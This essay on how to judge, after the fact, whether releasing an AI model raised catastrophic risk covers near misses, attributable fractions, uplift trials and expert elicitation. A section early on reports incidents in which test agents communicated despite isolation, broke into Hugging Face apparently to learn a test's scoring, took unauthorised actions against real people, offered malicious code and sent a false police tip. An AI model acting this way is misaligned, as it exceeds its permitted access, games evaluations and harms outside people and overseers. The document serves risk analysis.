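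People's response to a near miss also depends on how it is described. In a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, participants were less inclined to buy insurance for a house at risk from hurricanes after learning that it had escaped earlier storms. The effect was weaker when they also learned that a tree had hit a neighbour's car, which made the escape look more like a near disaster.

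Participants in an experiment lose little by choosing wrongly, but engineers have made similar mistakes when lives were at stake. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers on the US space shuttle documented damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets on flight after flight. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until the seals failed in 1986 and the crew of the *Challenger* died. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster.

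### Three AI incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how its scoring worked.

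The break-in happened, so it was a near miss only for something much worse. For a million people to die, the agents would have had to pursue a goal that led them to cause or accept mass deaths. They would also have had to reach systems that people's lives depend on, do lethal damage through them and keep going despite attempts to stop them.

Activity in the attack fell after many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many stopped then. The attack's end is somewhat reassuring if a safeguard stopped the runs, but not if they reached a time limit.

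Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with its own hacking test. In ten of 122 runs with several models, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took some, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

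According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting harm and that a software developer refused malicious code from the model. A catastrophe would have required the developer to accept the code, later checks to miss it, and the code to spread to software that controls something dangerous. Somebody, or the model itself, would then have had to use it to kill people. One developer's refusal is weak evidence of how often others would refuse.

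*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports the mildest of the three incidents. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice form, but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. The department processed none of them. A catastrophe would have required a model to make the same mistake while connected to something lethal, such as the controls of a chemical plant, with nobody checking its instructions before they took effect.

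### Why these incidents have no agreed probability

There is no agreed event tree for AI incidents. The NRC's first trees began with four disturbances and ended in a single kind of damage. A known set of safety systems stood between them, and regular tests showed how often each system failed. For AI, there is no agreed list of starting events, and an incident could lead to a million deaths in many ways. The safeguards include the developer's monitoring, the security of outside organisations and the model's own tendency to stop, and nobody has counted how often most of these work.

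The failures may also share a cause. Simple event trees multiply the chances of separate failures, which works only if one failure does not make the next more likely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they learned, so hundreds of others could exploit a weakness that one of them found.

Disagreements about each step also compound. Suppose two analysts agree that the AISI incident needed four more failures to become a catastrophe. If one gives each failure a chance of 1 in 10 and the other gives each 1 in 100, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. On the NRC's scale, the first estimate makes the incident an important precursor, while the second is a hundred times below the threshold for any precursor.

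Analysts could make more progress with a tree that ends earlier, for example at serious harm to an outside organisation, as the NRC's trees end at core damage. They could start with AISI's count of agents acting outside their limits, which happened in about 8 percent of runs. But those runs covered only two hacking challenges, so the rate could be very different for other tasks.

A count of AI near misses also depends on how hard people look for them. After AISI discovered its incident, it scanned about 40,000 earlier test records for similar behaviour. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and that the company did not detect it until late September. An increase in known incidents could therefore mean that models have become more dangerous, that developers run more tests or that developers search better. Sattison similarly warns against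 reading overall trends in risk from the NRC's reports, because the NRC's methods and criteria changed so much over the years.

### Testing a model and releasing it

All three incidents happened during tests and could have happened even if the companies had never offered the models to anyone outside except testers. A judge who compares the actual world with one where a model was tested but never released would therefore find much the same incidents in both, so they would add almost nothing to the estimated effect of the release. They matter much more for judging whether, and under what conditions, developers should build and test such models.

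The tests also give some evidence of what a released model might do, but test conditions often differ from those after release. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in hacking tests where its models reached the open internet because of a configuration mistake. Those models ran without the cyber safeguards the company puts on its released models. AISI says its test did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5.

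The difference is smaller for some users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, and iTnews notes that it lacks the safety classifiers (automatic filters) built into Fable 5, the company's generally available model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a test without safeguards is a much better guide to what that person could do.

Near misses that result from a model's release may be hard to trace to that model. For example, a criminal might use a publicly available model to break into a water company's systems, and an engineer might notice before anyone was poisoned. The company might never learn which model the criminal had used, and the developer might never hear of the attack.

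## Comparing groups and periods with and without the capability

A single incident rarely shows whether it would have happened without a particular AI model. When there are many events, an evaluator can compare how often they happen with and without the capability, and estimate what share of them the capability caused. This is possible for smaller harms, such as ransomware attacks, and for volunteers' success at tasks that resemble steps towards a weapon, but not for catastrophes that have never occurred.

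### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists express the result of such a comparison as the attributable fraction:

1 − p₀/p₁

Here p₀ is the probability of the event without the exposure and p₁ is the probability with it. If smokers get a disease twenty times as often as non-smokers, 95 percent of the cases among smokers are attributable to smoking. Climate scientists use the same formula for extreme weather and take p₀ from simulations of a climate without human influence. Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen estimated in 2004 that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a European summer as hot as that of 2003, which puts the attributable fraction at half or more.

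Suppose a country's hospitals suffer 100 ransomware attacks in the year before a model's release and 150 in the year after. If nothing else changed, the fraction attributable to the release is 1 − 100/150, or one third, which is 50 of the 150 attacks. An analyst cannot use the formula to identify which 50. Counting the attacks in which criminals used the model would not give the same number, because they might have used it in 120 attacks, most of which they would have carried out anyway with older tools. The 50 is also a net figure, since the release might have caused 80 attacks and prevented 30.

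Chance can also make the counts differ. If attacks arrive at random, counts of 100 and 150 are compatible with an underlying attack rate that is about 14 to 48 percent lower in one group or period than in the other. Counts of 10 and 15 have the same ratio but are compatible with no effect.

A judge who has both hazard rates can also apply the formula to catastrophic risk. In the earlier invented example, a release raised the yearly hazard from 0.010 to 0.012, so one sixth of the hazard after the release is attributable to the release.

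### Before and after, and a second group

A before-and-after comparison depends on the judge's estimate of what the count would have been without the release. Suppose recorded attacks on hospitals rise from 100 in the year before the release to 150 in the year after. If attacks had already been rising by ten a year, the judge should have expected 110, and the number attributable to the release falls from 50 to 40. A new reporting law could also raise the count, as could the model itself if hospitals use it to search their records and find attacks they would otherwise have missed.

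Adding a group that did not get the capability helps separate the capability's effect from other changes. The physician John Snow made such a comparison using London's cholera epidemics of 1849 and 1854. Between the epidemics, one water company moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, while a rival kept drawing from the dirty stretch of the Thames. Deaths fell by about a third in the districts that both companies supplied but rose slightly in those that only the rival supplied, whereas a milder epidemic would have reduced deaths in both.

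Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, compares the change in a group that received the capability with the change in a group that did not. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend if neither had received it. Suppose attacks on hospitals rose from 100 to 150 in a country where a model was released, and from 200 to 240 in a neighbouring country without the model. If attacks would otherwise have risen by the same percentage in both countries, the first country would have had 120, which leaves 30 to attribute to the release. If they would have risen by the same number, it would have had 140, which leaves 10. The judge has to decide which kind of trend the countries shared, and several years of earlier figures would help.

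A staggered release can provide better evidence. If a developer gives access to one group after another, the groups still waiting can be compared with those that already have it. An effect that appears each time another group gets access is unlikely to be a coincidence. The method assumes that the order of access is unrelated to how the groups would have fared anyway, and Anthropic's selection of defenders for Mythos Preview did not guarantee that. If the first groups have the best security staff, they will probably improve faster than the others even without the model. (Political scientists who compare nuclear-armed states with other states have a similar problem, since states do not acquire the bomb at random.) A developer could avoid this bias by drawing lots to decide which qualified applicants get access first.

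The groups must also not affect one another. When an early user finds a flaw in widely used software and the software's maker repairs it, the organisations still waiting for access benefit too, so the difference between the groups understates how much the release helped defence. Simple counts of flaws found or exploited since Mythos Preview have no unaffected group to compare against.

If a developer releases a model to everyone at once, there is no group without access to compare against. An evaluator can still compare heavy users with light ones, but people choose how much to use a model, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Countries sometimes lose access for legal reasons, as Italy did for about four weeks in spring 2023, when its data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe and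 found that the Italians' output dropped for two working days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools to bypass such blocks.

We might learn little about a model's effect on attacks from even a perfect national block. A criminal in a country with the model can attack a hospital in a country without it, so attacks may rise equally in both. Difference-in-differences would then estimate the effect as zero.

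### Trials with volunteers

Researchers cannot randomly give a dangerous capability to some criminals and withhold it from others, so they run uplift trials, which compare how well volunteers do a dangerous or proxy task with and without an AI system. If the researchers assign volunteers at random, the groups differ only by chance in everything except access, and the comparison requires no assumption about trends.

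*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Earlier studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search engines.

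Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they made was harmless. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The organisers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

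Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is no evidence that the models helped people finish, but the interval is too wide to rule out a doubling of the success rate. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

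The results for single tasks somewhat favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the models caused the whole difference, they account for about a fifth of the AI group's successes. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results. They estimate that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

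One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, reports an analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. One step it examined was choosing which pieces of DNA to join, which needs no manual skill. 56 people in the AI group were originally coded as getting this right, and 12 of them completed the task. But only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. On that count, up to 41 percent of those who could have succeeded at the bench did so, rather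 than 21 percent.

The 29 may have been the most able participants, so the others might not have done as well with better advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. So the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

The models of 2025 already helped novices a great deal with biology problems solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The study had 57 participants and was only partly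 randomised. Ten participants, who alternated between working with and without AI, did most of the written tasks.

For models released in 2026, the evidence comes mostly from small written exercises that developers ran themselves. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked each one for 18 errors that would make the procedure fail. Twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a protocol that would have worked. Ten people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, more than the 5.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, and with groups this small, an extra day can easily obscure a real difference between models or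 produce an apparent one.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who did not, and reported significant uplift. Its most striking result came from a study that had no group without AI. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. All six had Mythos 5, and two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours, and graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without AI to test that estimate.

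### From a trial to a risk estimate

An uplift trial measures success at a task, which is only part of a risk estimate. Murray and colleagues calculate the expected harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. A trial provides direct evidence only about the probability of success, and usually about just a few of the steps in an attempt.

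Suppose a path to catastrophe has five steps, and an attacker who reaches a given step has a 50, 40, 10, 50 or 20 percent chance of completing it, in that order. The chance of completing the whole path is 0.2 percent. A trial then shows that a model doubles the chance of success at the third step, from 10 to 20 percent. The chance of completing the whole path doubles only if the chances at the other steps stay the same.

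| What else changes | Chance of completing the path | Compared with 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | Doubled |
| The extra people who pass step three are half as likely to pass step four | 0.3% | Up by half |
| Tighter controls halve the chance of passing step two | 0.2% | Unchanged |
| The model also doubles the chance of passing step five | 0.8% | Quadrupled |

The case in the second row is quite likely, because people who needed help with one step may be worse at the next. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian networks, which give the probability of each step conditional on earlier ones, can represent this dependence, though someone still has to supply those probabilities.

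Small effects could also compound across steps. If a model multiplied the chance of success at each of the five steps by 1.42, the whole path would become almost six times as likely. The Active Site trial gives no clear sign of this, since the estimated ratio for completing all three core tasks was 1.32 in the same analysis.

The result also applies only to people like the volunteers. If novices account for a fifth of the total risk and a model doubles their success, the total goes up by 20 percent. Forecasters seem to reason this way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The forecasters gave a probability for each of several possible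 results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did.

Those three answers lie almost on a straight line, and extending it to the case where no novice succeeds gives a risk of about 0.2 percent. This suggests that the forecasters attribute more than half of today's risk to causes that novices' laboratory success does not affect, such as accidents in professional laboratories or attacks by trained biologists. These are the forecasters' judgments, which the trial cannot test.

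### Objections to uplift trials

Critics can object that the tasks are only proxies. The Active Site volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also did the steps separately and did not have to turn a virus into a weapon. A trial with these tasks could therefore find a large effect even if the real obstacles to an attack lay elsewhere. The reply is that trials are meant to measure particular steps, and the other steps need their own evidence. Most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues questioned thought that success in the trial would correlate strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus.

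A weak effect on a proxy task is not necessarily reassuring either. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, and that the simplest route to misuse needs little more than those skills. If so, AI adds little at those steps because they were never much of a barrier, and the risk without AI is higher than many people assume. The trial supports this argument for cell culture, where more than half of the internet group succeeded, but much less for the whole sequence, which over 90 percent of that group failed to complete in eight weeks.

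The choice to test novices is harder to defend. A trained biologist starts much closer to being able to build a working weapon, so a small improvement for trained people could matter more than a large one for beginners. A co-organiser of the trial, writing for METR (2026), accepts that it addressed a single threat. The co-organiser also says that trials with expert teams will be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Anthropic's exercises use people with doctorates, but in groups of a dozen or fewer and without laboratory work.

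Volunteers may also get less out of a model than a determined attacker would. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Two-fifths of the AI group in Active Site's study never uploaded a picture to a model. But the participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least, so more practice might not have changed the results much.

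A trial with the safeguards switched off suits an open-weight release. For a model available only through the company's servers, the judge also needs to know what share of attackers would get past the safeguards. If a model without safeguards doubles attackers' success rate, but only one attacker in ten can defeat the safeguards, the average success rate rises by 10 percent. Safeguards may stop fewer than nine in ten attackers. When Zhang and colleagues left them on, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

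Trials are also slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR notes that companies launched four leading models while it was running. The delay is a serious drawback for a company deciding whether to release its next model. It matters less for judging past releases, because someone assessing the releases of mid-2025 needs to know what models could do then. The control group had no language models, which is a bigger problem for that purpose. To find what a single release added, researchers would have to give the control group the models that were already available, as Anthropic did in effect when it tested Mythos Preview alongside Opus 4.6.

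### Common harms and catastrophic ones

Frauds and ransomware attacks are frequent enough for an evaluator to measure how a release changed them. But if ransomware attacks rise by half, the probability of a million deaths may rise by far more, far less or not at all, because different people are involved. Most criminals want money, while the few people who want mass death may lack something a model cannot supply, such as a laboratory. In that case, extra help with writing convincing emails would increase fraud without changing catastrophic risk.

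A new AI model might barely change the number of common attacks, because criminals already have many tools for them, but still give rare expertise to a group that has everything else it needs for a weapon. The nine models of cyberattacks that Murray and colleagues built show no consistent pattern in whether AI helps low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more, so evaluators cannot assume that an effect on one group applies to the other.

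Defenders also don't get the practice with engineered pandemics that banks get with fraud. Banks see fraud every day and adjust to each new method, which limits how far the losses can grow.

Reducing common harms can make the largest ones worse. For much of the twentieth century, American agencies tried to put out every forest fire quickly. Brush and dead wood built up, and in many dry forests the fires that escaped control became larger and more severe. Similarly, if nearly every organisation relied on the same AI tool to repair most everyday software flaws, successful attacks might become rarer, but a flaw in that tool could expose all those organisations at once.

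## Asking experts to judge after the fact

Near misses and trials provide only some of the numbers needed for a risk estimate, and people have to estimate the rest. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. Without this structure, an evaluator who asked a few specialists whether a release had been dangerous would mostly learn their existing views on AI risk.

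### From choosing the experts to combining their answers

The result can depend on which experts are asked. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, so a panel of specialists alone would have reported a higher risk. For a release such as Mythos Preview, the evaluator should recruit some people who expected it to help attackers and some who expected it to help defenders.

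The evaluator then defines the event and both worlds. The event might be a cyberattack that kills at least a million people within five years of the release, and the comparison world might be one in which Anthropic released the model a year later and its rivals kept to their own plans. If the evaluator leaves the comparison world vague, each expert will imagine a different one.

Experts should give separate probabilities of catastrophe for the world with the release and the world without it. If two experts both say a release doubled the risk, one may mean a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent and the other a rise from 10 to 20 percent. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, staff of the Forecasting Research Institute reported that members of the public gave very different answers about unlikely events depending on whether a survey asked for probabilities or odds. An evaluator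 can ask experts for both and have them reconcile any differences.

Breaking each estimate into parts shows where experts disagree. Suppose one expert thinks a release raised the risk by 1 percentage point and another thinks it lowered the risk by 0.5 points. When the evaluator asks for the parts, the first expert says that attackers' gains added 1.2 points and better defences removed 0.2. The second puts these figures at 0.4 and 0.9. They can then look for evidence on each part, such as how many of the flaws that defenders found were ones attackers could have used.

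The experts next explain their reasons to one another and revise their answers. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, they do this anonymously and in writing. A facilitator circulates all the answers and reasons, and everyone answers again. Anonymity makes it easier for junior specialists to contradict famous ones, and for famous specialists to change their minds.

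Murray and colleagues used a modified Delphi for one of their nine models of cyberattack. Nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a facilitated discussion in between. Their estimates of what AI added varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities, which cannot go above 100 percent. The experts also disagreed more as the tasks that defined the AI's ability got harder.

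Discussion doesn't always lead people to agree. Karger and colleagues studied participants who had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much.

By contrast, Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of outbreak risk converged after the forecasters saw one another's answers and the result of the laboratory trial with novices. New evidence may persuade people better than argument does. But people also move their answers towards the middle of the group's to avoid standing out, so the evaluator should keep both the first-round and the revised answers.

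### Weighting experts by their record

The simplest way to combine answers is to count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgment, developed an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the evaluator knows. For each question, an expert gives a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true value. Experts score well if their ranges are narrow and contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. Those who score below a cutoff get no weight.

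A well-calibrated expert should miss about one question on a ten-question test. Such an expert would miss five or more in fewer than two out of a thousand tests, so an expert who misses that many is almost certainly overconfident.

Weighting experts looks best when the same questions set the weights and test the result, which is not a fair test. Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the advantage was much less certain when researchers tested the weights on other questions. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke divided the test questions from 33 studies, using some to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting scored better than treating experts equally in 26 of the studies, on a measure that combined accuracy and narrowness. It won because its ranges were much narrower, though they contained the truth less reliably. That trade-off is doubtful for catastrophic risk, because the outcomes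 that weighting cuts from the range may be the ones that matter.

### Three experts and three averages

Suppose three experts each estimate the probability of a catastrophe with and without a capability. In each case, the arithmetic mean is the sum of the three probabilities divided by three. The geometric mean of odds is found by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), taking the cube root of their product, and converting the result back into a probability. The median is the middle estimate.

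| | Without | With | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 2% | +1.0 |
| Expert B | 1% | 0.5% | −0.5 |
| Expert C | 0.1% | 0.3% | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70% | 0.93% | +0.23 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.47% | 0.67% | +0.21 |
| Median | 1% | 0.5% | −0.5 |

The capability raised the risk by a third if we use the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates, and by 44 percent if we use the geometric mean of odds. It halved the risk if we use the median, even though two of the three experts think the risk went up.

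The median is misleading here because the middle answer comes from different experts in the two worlds. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating each expert's change and then taking the median of the changes, which is +0.2 points. Using the arithmetic mean gives +0.23 points whether the evaluator averages before or after calculating the changes.

Neither mean shows that expert B disagrees with the others about whether risk rose or fell. If B did well enough on test questions to earn more than about 55 percent of the weight, and A and C split the rest equally, the arithmetic mean would change from a rise to a fall. The evaluator should therefore publish the individual answers, or at least report that two experts saw an increase and one saw a decrease.

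Asking more people does not always make an average more stable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large collection of expert forecasts and found that the errors appear to be very fat-tailed, with a few enormous ones. He used simulated data to show that averages of such numbers may never stabilize. This problem is greatest for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, which the experts in the Delphi study also disagreed about most.

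### Knowing how things turned out

Experts who judge a past release already know that no catastrophe followed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of such knowledge in a 1975 paper, later reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes for each. One group read no ending, and four other groups each read a different ending presented as true. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

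Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, reading an outcome raised its estimated probability. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the estimated odds roughly doubled.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and the increase was 8.7 points. People therefore can't simply ignore an outcome they know when asked to.

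FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other experiments and real settings over fifty years, so the evidence for it does not depend on the original studies.

Hindsight could distort a comparison of two worlds because the experts know the outcome of only one of them. Expert A put the risk at 1 percent without the capability and 2 percent with it. If knowing that no catastrophe occurred halved A's estimate for the actual world but didn't change the estimate for the other, both would be 1 percent and the release would appear to have had no effect. The real distortion is probably smaller, because Fischhoff found that surprising outcomes had more influence than expected ones, and most people expect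 a year to pass without a catastrophe that kills a million people.

Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) note in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* that remedies for hindsight bias have worked in various fields. Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently works better than warning them about the bias, which does little. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. But asking for too many alternatives can backfire, because people who struggle to think of a tenth one may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable. The surest protection is a forecast written down before the release.

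Outcome bias is a different mistake that affects how people judge a decision even when they know exactly how risky it was. In the first experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients but would otherwise relieve pain and add five years of life. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success added 0.70 to the rating.

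Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, and those seven still showed the bias. In a later experiment, 40 people judged gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect the gambler of knowing something extra. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated a winning choice about 10 points higher than the same choice when it lost. They also gave lower ratings to people who declined a gamble that would have won. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 participants and found the bias again, including among people who said outcomes should not matter.

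Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, because an outsider can learn something from a bad result about what the decision-maker knew. This would apply to a developer that kept its test results secret. But once the experts have those test results, the outcome adds nothing to the case for or against the decision. An evaluator should collect the experts' probability estimates before asking them whether the release was justified, so that approval or blame does not influence the estimates.

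### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which a panel estimated risk under different conditions, much as a retrospective judge would. The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

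| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row included measures against jailbreaks and a requirement to keep the weights of the most advanced models closed. By these estimates, the safeguards and screening would together remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Companies have continued to publish the weights of strong models, so the 0.4 percent figure applies to stricter conditions than today's.

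Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on test questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test.

The difference between 0.3 and 1.5 percent can't be read as o3's effect on the yearly risk, because someone who learns that AI has passed a hard virology test also learns that AI in general has advanced faster than expected, and may raise the estimate for that reason too. To isolate the effect of one release, the evaluator would have to ask about two worlds that differ only in that release. The figures are also medians of the whole group, and the medians in different rows can come from different people, as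 in the example with three experts.

The panel's conditional estimate implied a 2028 risk of around 1.5 percent once o3 had passed the test. But when Parry and colleagues questioned a different panel later that year, the median was again 0.3 percent, for a slightly broader event. The new panel may have thought the test less important, or people may overestimate how much a hypothetical development will alarm them when it happens. Either way, researchers need to ask experts again after the condition has come true.

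The forecasters in the later survey made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much AI would help novices. They expected 27 percent of novices with language models to complete the core laboratory tasks, but only about 5 percent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent, while superforecasters predicted 16 percent. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Experts had earlier underestimated how well models would do on a written test, but raising the laboratory forecasts to correct for that would have made them even less accurate.

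### What the 2022 tournament showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the data for Karger and colleagues, had 169 participants and 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts 24.6 percent.

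The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports pooling forecasts.

Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term dangers, and this is the result that matters most for catastrophic risk. Evaluators therefore can't settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists by listening to whoever has forecast better so far. Weighting participants by their short-term scores would have had little systematic effect on the group's estimate of the risk by 2100.

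### Language models as estimators

Elicitation takes a lot of experts' time. Murray and colleagues had nine models of cyberattack, each with many probabilities and quantities to estimate, but their human panel covered only one. For the other eight, they instructed language models to play experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

The language models' probabilities were close to the human experts' on the risk model that both groups estimated. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, and so was the total risk they implied. This gap widened as the assumed capability of the AI increased. The language models also gave narrower ranges, especially for highly capable AI, where the human experts were least sure.

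Close agreement with humans is some reassurance, but both groups could still be wrong, since they may rely on the same published reports. Narrow ranges are not evidence of accuracy either, because copies of one model with different instructions share the same training and tend to share the same errors. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8, the average of a hundred copies is only about as reliable as the average of 1.25 independent estimators. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, although those models learn from much of the same text.

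A language model whose training data ended before a release has no information about what followed, so an evaluator could use it to get something like a forecast from release day, which living experts cannot give. The evaluator would have to check that the training data contained no later text. Such a model would also have little information about how its successors behave, and a developer's own model would be a poor choice for judging that developer's release.

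### Scoring a judgment about a catastrophe that did not happen

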